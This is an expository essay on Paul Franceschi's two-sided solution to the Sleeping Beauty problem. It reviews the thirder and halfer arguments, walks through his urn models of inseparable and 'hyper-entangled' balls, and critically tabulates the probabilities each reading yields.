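# Paul Franceschi's Two-Sided Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem

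## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the calculations behind 1/3 and 1/2

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability. In an experiment, a fair coin toss determines how many times a woman, Beauty, wakes up. When she wakes, without knowing what day it is, she must say how strongly she believes that the coin landed Heads. Some philosophers answer 1/3 and others 1/2. Each side can support its answer with a few lines of arithmetic, and they still disagree after a quarter of a century of argument.

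The philosopher Adam Elga gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had come across examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had made a case for each of two answers but declined to choose between them.

### The experiment and the question

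On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. A fair coin toss determines how often they wake her. If the coin lands Heads, they wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep until the experiment is over. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Every waking feels the same to her because her latest memory is of Sunday and nothing around her indicates the day. Each time she wakes, they ask her how confident she is that the coin landed Heads.

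A run is one performance of the experiment from the toss to the end, and a waking is an occasion on which the researchers wake and question Beauty. A run has one waking if the coin lands Heads and two if it lands Tails. In Elga's story, a drug resets Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. He points out that the puzzle arises even if no such drug exists, because Beauty only has to believe that the set-up is as described. His question is about her first waking, which is always on Monday. But Beauty cannot tell that it is her first, and she has the same evidence on Tuesday, so the same answer is right on both days.

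The researchers ask Beauty for a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who knows that a coin is fair, and knows nothing else about the toss, should have a credence of 1/2 in Heads. Most of the claims in which people have credences are about what the world is like, but "Today is Monday" is a self-locating claim, a claim about where or when one is. A person could know the entire history of the world without knowing whether it is true. For example, if Beauty knew that the coin had landed Tails and that the researchers would wake her on both days, she would know every fact about the run but still not know which of the two days it was.

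To handle such cases Elga borrows a device from the philosopher David Lewis, the centered possible world, which is a complete way the world might be together with a particular person and a particular time in it. When Beauty wakes, three possibilities of this sort are open to her:

- the coin landed Heads and it is Monday (Heads-Monday);
- the coin landed Tails and it is Monday (Tails-Monday);
- the coin landed Tails and it is Tuesday (Tails-Tuesday).

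Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday are two positions within the same world. Heads is true only in Heads-Monday, so Beauty's credence in Heads equals her credence in Heads-Monday. The problem is how she should divide a total credence of 1 among the three possibilities.

### The case for 1/3

People who hold that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 are thirders, and their quickest argument is a count. Imagine that the researchers perform the experiment 1000 times. The coin lands Heads in about 500 runs, which yield 500 Heads-Monday wakings. The other 500 runs yield 500 Tails-Monday wakings and 500 Tails-Tuesday wakings. That makes 1500 wakings, and in 500 of them the coin has landed Heads:

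500/1500 = 1/3.

Thirders argue that because Beauty cannot tell which of the 1500 awakenings she is in, her credence in Heads should be 1/3. They add that the same reasoning holds when the researchers run the experiment only once.

Nobody disputes these figures, but the coin also landed Heads in 500 of the 1000 runs, and someone who favours 1/2 can cite that fraction with equal justification. The two sides disagree mostly about whether Beauty's credence should follow the share of wakings or the share of runs, and the count doesn't settle that. This may be why Elga, who presents the count as the natural first thought in favour of 1/3, bases his own case on an argument about a single run.

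That argument compares the three possibilities two at a time. Suppose that the researchers told Beauty, just after waking her, that the coin had landed Tails. She would then know that she was in Tails-Monday or Tails-Tuesday. The two feel exactly alike, and exactly the same things are true of the world in both, so she should give them equal credence. The principle at work here is a very modest relative of the old and troublesome rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely whenever one has no reason to prefer any of them. It covers only positions that a person cannot tell apart and that lie within a single world. Now, her credence after learning something should equal the credence she already had on the supposition that it was true, a rule known as conditionalization. So the two Tails wakings must have been level before she learned anything:

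P(Tails-Monday) = P(Tails-Tuesday).

The comparison between the two Monday possibilities turns on when the toss takes place. The researchers need the coin only to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday. They could toss it on Sunday night, or they could wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep and toss it then. Elga holds that her credence in Heads should be the same either way, and so he supposes that they toss it after the Monday waking. Let the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday. She is in Heads-Monday or Tails-Monday, and which of them it is depends on a fair coin that is still waiting for its toss. Her credence that such a coin will land Heads should surely be 1/2. So P(Heads | Monday), her credence in Heads on the supposition that it is Monday, is 1/2, and hence

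P(Heads-Monday) = P(Tails-Monday).

All three credences are therefore equal, and since they add up to 1, each of them is 1/3.

There is something odd about this result, and Elga is open about it. Beauty's credence in Heads was 1/2 on Sunday and drops to 1/3 on Monday, yet she has learned nothing in between, at least if learning means ruling out some way the world might have been. She knew all along that the researchers would wake her on Monday. Her mind has not failed her either, because the drug comes only after the waking. What has changed, on his explanation, is the bearing that the time has on the coin. On Sunday it had none. On waking, her credence in Heads is 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday, and her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by how likely she thinks each day:

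(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

Elga's answer of 1/3 conflicts with Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which many had found attractive. In its cautious form, the principle is that a person who is certain she will have a particular credence tomorrow, and who expects neither new information nor any mental mishap before then, ought to have that credence already. Beauty meets these conditions on Sunday, yet Elga holds that her credence in heads should be 1/2 then and 1/3 when she wakes on Monday.

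### The case for 1/2

Halfers hold that Beauty's credence in Heads on waking should be 1/2. David Lewis gave the classic defence of this position in *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga* (2001). He agreed that the two Tails wakings deserve equal credence but rejected the drop from 1/2 to 1/3. On his view, only new and relevant evidence should change a credence, a rule that Lennart Ackermans (2026) calls the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. Beauty would wake and face the researchers however the coin fell, so waking gives her no new evidence about the toss, and her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2, as it was on Sunday.

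The other figures follow from that. Tails has the remaining 1/2, and the two Tails wakings share it equally, with 1/4 each. Monday covers Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday, so

P(Monday) = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4,

which leaves 1/4 for Tuesday. If the researchers then tell Beauty that it is Monday, conditionalization takes her credence in Heads to

P(Heads | Monday) = (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

This last number is hard to believe. If the coin is tossed on Monday night, Beauty knows that it is Monday, that the coin is fair and that it has not been tossed yet. She is nevertheless supposed to be twice as confident of Heads as of Tails. Lewis saw the difficulty and accepted the number. He held that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future, which entitles her to depart from the known chance of the coin. Ackermans describes the result as "a bitter pill to swallow" and reports that many regard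 Lewis's position as implausible though coherent.

### Where the calculations part

Since Elga and Lewis agree about the two Tails wakings, a single formula covers them both. Let h be Beauty's credence in Heads on waking. Each Tails waking then gets (1 − h)/2, and

P(Heads | Monday) = h / (h + (1 − h)/2) = 2h/(1 + h).

If h is 1/3, Beauty's credence in Heads after she learns it is Monday is 1/2, and if h is 1/2, it is 2/3. For any h strictly between 0 and 1, her credence rises, because learning that it is Monday rules out one of the two Tails wakings and leaves the only Heads waking possible. So if she treats the two Tails wakings alike and updates by conditionalization, her credence in Heads can be 1/2 before or after she learns it is Monday, but not both. Elga starts from the 1/2 that seems right for a fair coin when Beauty knows it is Monday, and works back to 1/3. Lewis thinks her credence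 should be 1/2 before she is told the day, which seems right for someone who has learned nothing, and works forward to 2/3.

A double halfer holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom (2007) defends a "hybrid" model of this kind in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*. This view appears to violate conditionalization, and its defenders either argue that the violation is only apparent or replace conditionalization with another rule. Cozic's *Imaging and Sleeping Beauty* replaces it with "imaging", which moves the credence of an excluded possibility to the nearest remaining one.

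Lewis's calculation depends on the claim that waking gives Beauty no evidence about the coin. One natural objection adds a fourth possibility, Heads-Tuesday, in which the coin has landed Heads and Beauty sleeps through the day. If all four possibilities start with a credence of 1/4, then waking does give her evidence, because it rules out Heads-Tuesday and raises the other three to 1/3 each. Halfers reply that Beauty is never in a position to consider Heads-Tuesday possible, since on Sunday she knows that it is Sunday, and by the time she wakes Heads-Tuesday is already ruled out.

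Ackermans tries to supply the missing standpoint by giving Beauty dreams. Early each morning she has a lucid dream, one in which she knows that she is dreaming, and she reasons as well asleep as awake. She has this dream whichever way the coin lands, so by Lewis's own rule her credence in Heads during it is still 1/2. But she does not know which day it is. Some of that 1/2 must therefore belong to Heads-Tuesday, and her credence in Heads-Monday, call it x, is less than 1/2. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out Heads-Tuesday. Conditionalization gives

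P(Heads) = x / (x + 1/2),

and for any x below 1/2 this comes to less than 1/2. To reach the thirder's exact figure takes two more assumptions: that the dreaming Beauty thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely, and that she treats the day and the coin as independent. Then x is 1/4, and P(Heads) is (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

A Lewisian can still say that a Beauty who calculates in her sleep faces a different problem from the original one. Ackermans replies that nothing in the original description forbids dreams, and that anyone who objects this way gives up the idea that evidence alone limits what a person may reasonably believe. His argument is probably not the outright refutation he takes it to be, since it depends on treating the dream as an ordinary state of rational belief. But it does create a difficulty for the Lewisian, who would have to say that Beauty's answer on waking depends on whether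 she had just been dreaming, even though she dreams in the same way whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

Thirders account for the majority of published positions, by Ackermans's reckoning, but new defences of Lewis have kept appearing, among them one by Schwarz in 2025. The rival values on waking are these:

| Beauty's credence in | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday | 2/3 | 3/4 |
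| Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Heads, given that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Paul Franceschi (2010), in *A Two-Sided Ontological Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, proposes that 1/3 and 1/2 are both correct, each under a different reading of what a "waking" is. He models the two readings with an imaginary urn in which some of the balls are inseparably linked in pairs. He deposited the preprint on PhilSci-Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science, on 29 October 2010. It succeeds a 2008 version titled *An Ontological Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*.

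## What counts as one waking: Franceschi's argument from 2003 to 2008

Franceschi first used the idea of inseparable pairs seven years before the 2010 preprint, to defend 1/2 as the only right answer. In *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland*, Franceschi (2003) argued that thirders miscount the wakings, and he kept that argument in revisions in 2004 and 2005. He later drew a different conclusion from the premise behind it, though the premise itself has hardly changed, even in its wording.

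### Wholes and parts

Franceschi accepts that counting can give the right probability. He starts with a case he considers uncontroversial, from the philosopher John Leslie. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others each receive one several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which of the two centuries it is should put the probability of being among the three at 3/5003. The emeralds are like three red balls and five thousand green balls in an urn, so the probability is a simple proportion.

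He then brings in a coin. An urn contains one red ball and one green ball. If the coin lands Heads, a filter makes the green ball impossible to see or feel, so a person reaching in can find only the red one. If it lands Tails, both balls are within reach. The red ball stands for a Monday waking, the green ball for a Tuesday waking, and the filter for the fact that Beauty sleeps through Tuesday after Heads. For a single draw,

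P(red) = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4,

which leaves 1/4 for green. These are Lewis's figures for Monday and Tuesday. But 1000 repetitions would supply about 1000 red balls, half of them after Heads and half after Tails, and 500 green ones. Anyone who pools them all in one big urn will get 2/3 and 1/3, which are the thirder's figures.

Franceschi assumes that one of these calculations must be right, so if the pooling is illegitimate, 3/4 stands. His case against pooling rests on the premise that when the coin lands Tails, Beauty cannot wake on Monday without also waking on Tuesday, or the reverse. Because the two wakings are inseparable, he argues, they are parts of a single object, while a Heads waking has no such partner and is a whole object by itself. A thirder who adds 500 Heads-Monday wakings to 500 Tails-Monday and 500 Tails-Tuesday wakings is therefore adding wholes to parts, like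 someone who adds one shop's bicycles to another shop's wheels and gives the total as a number of vehicles.

The rules of the experiment guarantee that the two Tails wakings always occur together, but it is much less clear that this makes them one object, or that it should affect the count. If half of a hospital's deliveries are of single babies and half are of twins, then two thirds of the babies are twins, even though twins always arrive together. A nurse who picks up a baby at random should be 2/3 confident that it is a twin, and she has no reason to count each twin as half a baby. The example shows that inseparability alone is not enough to make something count for less. It doesn't prove the thirder right, because halfers deny that Beauty's present waking is like a random pick from all the wakings.

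Franceschi could reply that the nurse can pick up one twin without the other, whereas anyone who draws one of his inseparable balls draws both. Whether Beauty's wakings are inseparable in this way depends on what corresponds to a draw. If a draw is a whole run of the experiment, a Tails run produces both wakings. If a draw is Beauty's finding herself awake now, she gets only one of them, because she is never awake on Monday and Tuesday at once.

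The premise is harder to defend in the January 2004 revision, *Sleeping Beauty in Flatland*, where Franceschi (2004) applies it to Bostrom's "Incubator", a machine that tosses a fair coin and creates people according to the result. In Franceschi's version, Heads produces one man, with a black beard, and Tails produces two, the first with a black beard and the second with a white one. Each man is alone in a dark room and has to estimate the probability that his own beard is black. Franceschi answers 3/4 because he treats the two men created after Tails as a single object, like the two Tails balls, although two men in separate rooms are surely two objects.

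### Counting in halves

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Problem of World Reduction*, Franceschi (2005) treats a Tails waking as only part of an object and counts it as one half. He derives this value from an exchange rate between two imaginary worlds. In one, every object is a single ball, as in an ordinary urn. In the other, every object has two inseparable parts, which may be both red, both green, or one of each. He supposes that a red ball entering the two-part world becomes one object with two red parts. In the other direction, two red-and-green objects become one red ball and one green ball, so a single red-and-green object is worth half a red ball and half a green one.

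Heads supplies one red ball and Tails supplies one red-and-green object. Converted into single balls, they come to

1 red + ½ red + ½ green = 1½ red + ½ green.

Doubling everything removes the halves and leaves three red balls and one green, so the probability of red, or Monday, is 3/4. Lewis's other figures also follow. Heads accounts for two of the four balls, so its probability is 1/2, and for two of the three red balls, so its probability given Monday is 2/3.

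Over 1000 runs, the 500 Heads wakings count for 500 on this scheme, and the 1000 Tails wakings together count for another 500. The total must equal the number of runs, 1000, because every run counts for 1 and a Tails run divides its 1 between two wakings. So counting in halves is another way of counting runs, and it gives no independent reason for preferring runs to wakings. The argument depends entirely on the exchange rate, which Franceschi defends only as the most natural one. A thirder could just as well say that each part is worth one ball. The red-and-green object would then be worth one red ball and one green ball, the total would be two red to one green, and the probability of Monday would be 2/3.

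Franceschi put the same rule more plainly in a letter, saying that a Heads waking on Monday counts as one object and each Tails waking as half of one. Laurent Delabre quotes the letter in *La Belle au bois dormant*, a French survey of the debate from 2008. As Delabre reads him, Franceschi accepts counting but wants people to count groups of wakings, where a Heads waking is a group with one member. This separates him from Leslie, another halfer, who thinks that imagining many repetitions leads people astray and who defends 1/2 for an experiment that takes place only once. Franceschi found the distinction between single and repeated experiments strange, and on his scheme the answer is 1/2 however often the researchers repeat the experiment.

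Franceschi draws on two American philosophers, W. V. Quine and Nelson Goodman. Quine had discussed "reduction", which means reinterpreting a theory so that one set of objects replaces another. Goodman had remarked in *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) that people do not put "tomatoes and triangles and typewriters and tyrants and tornadoes" into a single kind. Franceschi concludes that familiar things such as single balls and single wakings are not the only objects that can properly be used to calculate probabilities, and that a ball can be a whole in one world and a part in another. That may be right, but if what counts as an object is relative in this way, it is hard to see why the thirder's choice of objects should be a mistake. The appeal to Goodman fits the view that both counts are legitimate much better than the view Franceschi held in 2005.

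### The reply to Elga

Elga's argument for 1/3 concerns a single run, so it doesn't add wholes to parts. In 2005 Franceschi nevertheless tried to block it with the same premise. He accepts that Beauty should give the two Tails wakings equal credence, because they are objects of the same type. He rejects the other equality, between Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday, which Elga derives from the claim that Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 in Heads if she knows it is Monday. Franceschi argues that a Tails-Monday waking is inseparable from a Tails-Tuesday waking, which makes it too unlike a Heads-Monday waking, which has no such counterpart, for Elga to apply the Principal Principle, Lewis's rule that a person's credence in an outcome should match its known chance. He also mentions the possible objection that Elga assumes the very probability of Heads that is in dispute, but sets it aside as a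 red herring.

This is a weak reply. Elga needs the coin to be fair and Beauty to have no evidence about how it will land, but he doesn't need the two Monday wakings to be alike. He had also considered the fact that she will wake on Tuesday only if the coin lands Tails, and called it irrelevant. Saying that the two wakings are of different types restates that fact without explaining why it should bear on a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Lewis at least offered an explanation when he claimed that learning it is Monday gives Beauty evidence about the future.

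One of Delabre's examples shows the difficulty, although he directs it at Lewis's 2/3 in general. Suppose that after Tails the researchers do not wake Beauty on Tuesday but hide a rose behind her pillow while she sleeps. She wakes on Monday knowing this rule. Her credence in Heads should be 1/2, and so should her credence that she will find a rose at the end. Yet her Monday waking after Tails is as inseparable from the rose as it was from the second waking. Franceschi could reply that two wakings form one object but a waking and a rose do not. He would then have to explain why the resemblance between Tuesday's event and Monday's should affect her credence about the coin, and Delabre sees no reason why it should.

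### Sleeping Beauty in Flatland

The title of the 2003 paper comes from a variant that Franceschi designed to support his diagnosis. He wanted a case with the structure of the original problem in which nobody would be tempted to count as thirders do. He took the setting from Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* (1884), a short novel about a two-dimensional world. Researchers give Beauty a cube and put her to sleep. If a fair coin lands Heads, they place her and the cube in Flatland, where the third dimension is invisible and she will see a square. If it lands Tails, they place her and the cube in three-dimensional Spaceland, where she will see the cube. In either case they wake her once. Over 1000 runs she will see about 500 squares and 500 cubes, so 1/2 seems the obvious probability of Heads.

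Franceschi then defines a "quasi-cube" as a cube with one face missing. Anyone who sees a cube also sees the square and the quasi-cube that make it up. So over 1000 runs Beauty sees 500 squares after Heads, 500 squares after Tails and 500 quasi-cubes after Tails. Since 500 of these 1500 objects go with Heads, someone reasoning like a thirder could conclude that the probability of Heads is 1/3. Nobody would be persuaded, because a cube is plainly one object. Franceschi holds that the original problem is the same, except that its parts are spread over time instead of space. On his account, people accept the thirder's count there only because single wakings are familiar objects, unlike quasi-cubes.

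The explanation is probably that Beauty doesn't know which of two wakings she is in in the original problem, rather than familiarity. Without that uncertainty, nobody would have thought of counting the wakings one by one. In Flatland and Spaceland she wakes exactly once however the coin lands, and after Tails she sees the square and the quasi-cube together, so she never has to wonder which part of the cube is in front of her. If the researchers woke her twice after Tails, in the dark and with amnesia in between, and put the square beside her on one day and the quasi-cube on the other, the old disagreement would return. Franceschi had dropped the variant by December 2005.

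### Delabre's criticism and the 2008 version

Franceschi kept the urn with the hidden green ball longer, but Delabre criticized it too. Delabre, himself a double halfer, agrees that someone who draws a red ball from this urn should raise her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3, since 1000 draws yield about 750 red balls, about 500 of them after Heads. But a similar count doesn't support 2/3 in Beauty's case, because in 1000 runs she wakes on 1000 Mondays, and only about 500 of those follow Heads.

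The two counts differ because the urn allows only one draw. After Tails, a person draws either the red ball or the green ball, and the other remains a mere possibility. Beauty actually wakes on both days after Tails, though she does not remember one waking during the other. A single draw therefore cannot represent her situation.

A follower of Lewis could answer that Beauty's credence need not match any count of Mondays. That would defend the figure of 2/3, but not the urn as a model of her situation. The urn also conflicts with Franceschi's own premise. He holds that nobody can draw the red ball after Tails without also drawing the green one, but he gets 3/4 by assuming that a draw after Tails produces red half the time and green half the time. If the two balls are inseparable, any draw after Tails produces both, and a red ball is drawn every time, whether the coin lands Heads or Tails.

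In the version he deposited on 18 November 2008, Franceschi replaced the old model with an "Entanglement urn", in which some balls have properties that normal balls lack. He endorsed the halfer's value for Heads on waking and the thirder's values for the conditional probabilities, and said that "original conclusions" followed about waking on Monday. So Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 given that it is Monday, as double halfers also hold. He no longer accepted Lewis's value of 2/3 for Heads given Monday.

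Simple arithmetic suggests why he needed an original conclusion about Monday. If the coin lands Heads, Beauty's only waking is on Monday, so by the usual definition of conditional probability

P(Heads | Monday) = P(Heads) / P(Monday).

Both probabilities of Heads can be 1/2 only if P(Monday) is 1. In the ordinary sense of "waking on Monday", P(Monday) is less than 1, because Beauty can't rule out that it is Tuesday. Anyone who wants to keep both values and the usual definition must therefore give "waking on Monday" another sense.

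In November 2008, Franceschi adopted the thirders' value of 1/2 for Heads given Monday, but he had not yet accepted 1/3 as an answer to the main question of what Beauty's credence in Heads should be when she wakes. He may have accepted it soon afterwards, since Delabre's bibliography lists a paper titled *A Two-Sided Ontological Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem* under 2008, two years before the date of the preprint that now has that title.

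## The urn of linked balls and its two sets of probabilities

In the 2010 preprint, Franceschi accepts both 1/3 and 1/2. He still holds that Beauty's two wakings after Tails are inseparable, but he now uses that premise to distinguish two senses of "waking on Monday", each with its own set of probabilities.

### How the urn works

Franceschi begins with an urn that a visitor has several hours to examine. It holds 1000 red balls and 500 green ones. Half of the red balls are ordinary, and each of the other 500 is linked to a green ball. If the visitor removes, returns or destroys one ball of a linked pair, the same happens to the other. Adding an ordinary red ball therefore raises only the number of red balls, while adding a linked red ball also raises the number of green balls.

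He calls this a "hyper-entanglement urn", after the entangled particles of quantum physics, whose states are so closely correlated that physicists describe the pair as a whole. The name is only a comparison, and the calculations use no physics. He also considers treating a linked pair as one object in two places at once, but does not pursue the idea.

The experimenter then empties the urn and tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, he puts in one ordinary red ball. If it lands Tails, he puts in one linked pair, a red ball and a green ball. The room is dark, so a person reaching in cannot see the colour of the ball she catches or tell whether it has a partner. As she catches it, the experimenter asks her how likely it is that the coin landed Heads. As in the earlier urns, red stands for Monday and green for Tuesday.

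Franceschi offers this urn as a replacement for the standard urn, in which all the balls are separate and each stands for one waking. He claims that both camps rely on a standard urn, thirders openly and halfers less so, and that they differ only about its contents. After 1000 runs, the thirder's urn would hold 1000 red balls and 500 green ones. The halfer's would hold 750 red and 250 green, because Lewis's credence in Monday is 3/4. Franceschi concedes that Lewis never argued from an urn, and that the halfer's urn would have been a poor argument for 1/2. He rejects both urns because a person could draw a Tails-Monday ball without its Tuesday partner.

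### Two readings of "drawing a red ball"

Suppose the coin lands Tails and the person picks the green ball, which brings the linked red ball out of the urn with it. Franceschi thinks that whether she has "drawn a red ball" depends on what one means. On the ball-as-colour reading, which he marks ↑, each ball counts separately, so she has not. On the ball-as-object reading, which he marks →, a linked pair counts as one thing and drawing either ball draws both, so she has. A Monday waking can be read in the same two ways, as a stretch of time or as an object.

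For the colour reading he uses the urn with 1000 red and 500 green balls. The probability of red is

P(R↑) = 1000/1500 = 2/3,

which leaves 1/3 for green. Heads accounts for 500 of the 1500 balls, so P(Heads↑) is 1/3. It also accounts for 500 of the 1000 red balls, so P(Heads | R↑) is 1/2.

For the object reading he goes back to a single toss. After Heads, the only ball in the urn is red. After Tails, a red ball comes out whichever ball the hand closes on. So

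P(R→) = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1) = 1.

A green ball never comes out after Heads and always does after Tails:

P(G→) = (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

The two probabilities add up to 1.5. There is no mistake in this, since probabilities have to add up to 1 only if exactly one of the events must happen, and after Tails both of these do. For Heads itself he follows Lewis and leaves P(Heads→) at 1/2, so by Bayes' rule

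P(Heads | R→) = P(Heads) × P(R→ | Heads) / P(R→) = (1/2 × 1) / 1 = 1/2.

Heads is therefore 1/2 both on waking and given Monday, as Franceschi had already held in 2008.

Piva and Ruffolo (2024) get the same numbers without linked balls in *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem*. They treat the coin toss as the only random event and list what happens on each day after each result. Beauty wakes on Monday with probability 1 and on Tuesday with probability 1/2, and the probability that the coin lands Heads and she wakes on Monday is 1/2. They assign these values to the experimenters, who know what day it is. The object reading is therefore ordinary probability applied to a whole run. On this reading, "Monday" means that the run includes a Monday waking, whether or not it is Beauty's current one.

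Franceschi makes a similar point. He associates the colour reading with "this ball is red", which is indexical, meaning that what it refers to depends on who says it and when. It expresses the point of view of someone inside the experiment who is thinking about her present waking. He associates the object reading with "the ball is red", which expresses an external point of view. The second sentence is clumsy because after Tails "the ball is green" would be just as true. "A red ball comes out" is closer to what he calculates.

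Other writers have drawn the same distinction without concluding that both answers are right. Salmon, in *Sleeping Beauty*, separates the information that Beauty is having this particular waking from the information that she has some waking or other. He argues that she learns the former, that it supports 1/3, and that halfers confuse it with the latter. *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that "this awakening happens on Monday" has no well-defined probability, because after Tails the Monday and Tuesday wakings both happen and so do not exclude each other. According to the post, only "a Monday awakening happens in this experiment" has one, and it is 1. The post concludes that the answer for Heads is 1/2 and that 1/3 is an error. So a reader who finds the distinction clear still needs a reason to think that both readings are legitimate answers to the researchers'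 question. Franceschi says that the word "waking" is ambiguous in the problem statement. But the researchers ask Beauty about the coin, and it isn't obvious how an ambiguity in "waking" affects a question about Heads.

### The comparison with Elga and Lewis

Here are Franceschi's values beside those of the two sides he hopes to reconcile:

| Probability of | Elga | Colour reading (↑) | Lewis | Object reading (→) |
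|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Monday (red) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Tuesday (green) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Heads, given Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The colour reading reproduces all of Elga's figures. The object reading matches Lewis's figures only in the 1/2 for Heads, and in the abstract Franceschi says only that it "echoes" the argument for 1/2.

Franceschi misclassifies Lewis's view when he tabulates his results. He lists Lewis's 3/4 and 2/3 as values for the ball as object and gives halfers no values for red or green as colour. But Lewis's 3/4 is Beauty's credence that today is Monday. That is a claim about her present waking, so by Franceschi's own test it belongs with "this ball is red". Elga's 2/3 is a credence in the same claim. Lewis and Elga mean the same thing by "Monday" and assign different probabilities to the claim, so distinguishing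 two senses of the word does not settle their disagreement.

The colour reading is also in tension with a complaint Franceschi repeats earlier in the preprint, that thirders add whole objects to parts of objects when they pool the three kinds of ball. He pools the same three kinds himself, counting each as 1, to get 2/3 for red as colour. Perhaps he means that the addition is wrong only for someone who takes the balls as objects. If so, the complaint doesn't apply to thirders, who never took them that way, and it is unclear why the standard urn is a mistake for their purposes.

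The object reading has a problem with how it counts. Franceschi says that the full urn contains 1000 objects, 500 ordinary red balls and 500 pairs. He imagines removing the ordinary balls first, then emptying the urn of pairs by reaching alternately for a red ball and a green one. Each reach removes a whole pair, so one takes hold of 250 red balls and 250 green ones. With the 500 ordinary balls, that makes 750 red and 250 green "as objects". He points out that this urn corresponds exactly to Lewis's calculation, and says that it makes sense now that the balls are linked.

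But a count of 750 red out of 1000 would give red a probability of 3/4, and he has just argued that as an object its probability is 1. The 750 counts only the times the hand closes on a red ball, whereas the probability of 1 also covers the times a red ball comes out because the hand has closed on its partner. Counting everything that comes out in the 1000 draws gives 1000 red balls and 500 green. The count of 250 green depends on the instruction to alternate. A person who always reached for the red ball of a pair would count 1000 red and no green, and one who always reached for the green would count 500 of each. So the match with Lewis is built into the procedure. It carries over from 2005, when Franceschi counted each Tails ball as a half and got the same three-to-one ratio.

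In 2005 Franceschi also tried to answer Elga's argument from learning that it is Monday. The 2010 preprint doesn't mention that argument, but it still needs an answer, even though the probability of Heads given Monday is 1/2 on both readings. In Elga's story the researchers tell Beauty something she did not know, that today is Monday. On the object reading "Monday" was certain from the start, so hearing it tells her nothing and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. But if "today is Monday" has a probability of its own and the two Tails wakings are equally likely, a Beauty who answers 1/2 on waking should move to Lewis's 2/3 by conditionalization when she hears the news. Franceschi could consistently say that news about today belongs to the colour reading, on which her credence rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but he would then be conceding that the object reading cannot represent what she has learned.

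### Separating the draw from the colour

Franceschi's two sets of values differ in both the meaning of "red" and the urn used for the draw. "Red" means either that the ball the hand touches is red or that a red ball comes out. He takes the colour values from an urn that holds the balls of 1000 runs and the object values from an urn filled by a single toss. After a single toss, the urn contains either one red ball or one ball of each colour, so it is never two-thirds red. Varying the meaning and the urn separately shows which of them changes the probability of Heads.

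In a single run, if the hand is equally likely to touch either ball after Tails, the three possible results are an ordinary red ball (1/2), a linked red ball (1/4) and a linked green ball (1/4). The touched ball is red with probability 3/4, so the probability of Heads given that it is red is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. A red ball comes out in every case, so learning that one has come out leaves the probability of Heads at 1/2.

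We can also pool 1000 runs and make the hand equally likely to touch any of the 1500 balls. "Heads" here means that the touched ball comes from a run in which the coin landed Heads. This is true of 500 balls, so the probability of Heads is 1/3. The touched ball is red with probability 2/3, and half of the red balls come from Heads runs. Every ball is either red or linked to a red one, so a red ball again comes out every time. Learning that a red ball came out therefore does not change the probability of Heads.

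| Probability of | One run, one ball touched | 1000 runs pooled, one of 1500 balls touched |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The touched ball is red | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, given that the touched ball is red | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A red ball comes out | 1 | 1 |
| A green ball comes out | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, given that a red ball comes out | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Lewis's figures are in the left-hand column, in the rows about the touched ball, and Elga's are in the same rows on the right. Franceschi's object values are on the left, in the rows about what comes out. Heads has one value in each column, however one understands "red". That value changes with the way the person makes the draw. This is closer to the ambiguity Groisman (2008) proposed in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, between putting a ball into a box and picking one out of the full box, than to an ambiguity about colours and objects.

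One of Franceschi's own variants supports the same conclusion. In it, the researchers wake Beauty twice on Monday after Tails, which he models with a linked pair of red balls. Every ball is now red, so "drawing a red ball" has a probability of 1 on either reading and the ambiguity disappears. But Beauty still wakes twice after Tails and once after Heads, and thirders and halfers would disagree about the probability of Heads as before.

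Not everyone would accept the 1/2 at the top of the left-hand column. Salmon describes a nearly identical urn, without links, in which someone puts in a ball on Monday, adds another on Tuesday if the coin lands Tails, and draws one at random on Wednesday. He puts the probability that the drawn ball was alone in the urn at 1/3, because 1000 runs would involve 1500 balls, of which 500 would be alone. He grants that before the draw the chance of drawing a lone ball is 1/2, but says the question is about the ball, not the draw. This is hard to accept for an urn, because 1000 runs produce 1000 drawn balls, about 500 of which were alone, and the person holding a drawn ball knows it is one of those 1000. Nobody drew the other 500. Piva and Ruffolo, who favour 1/3 for Beauty herself, also say that picking a ball after a single toss gives 1/2. Salmon's figure would be right if someone asked about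 every ball in turn, as the researchers do when they question Beauty at every waking.

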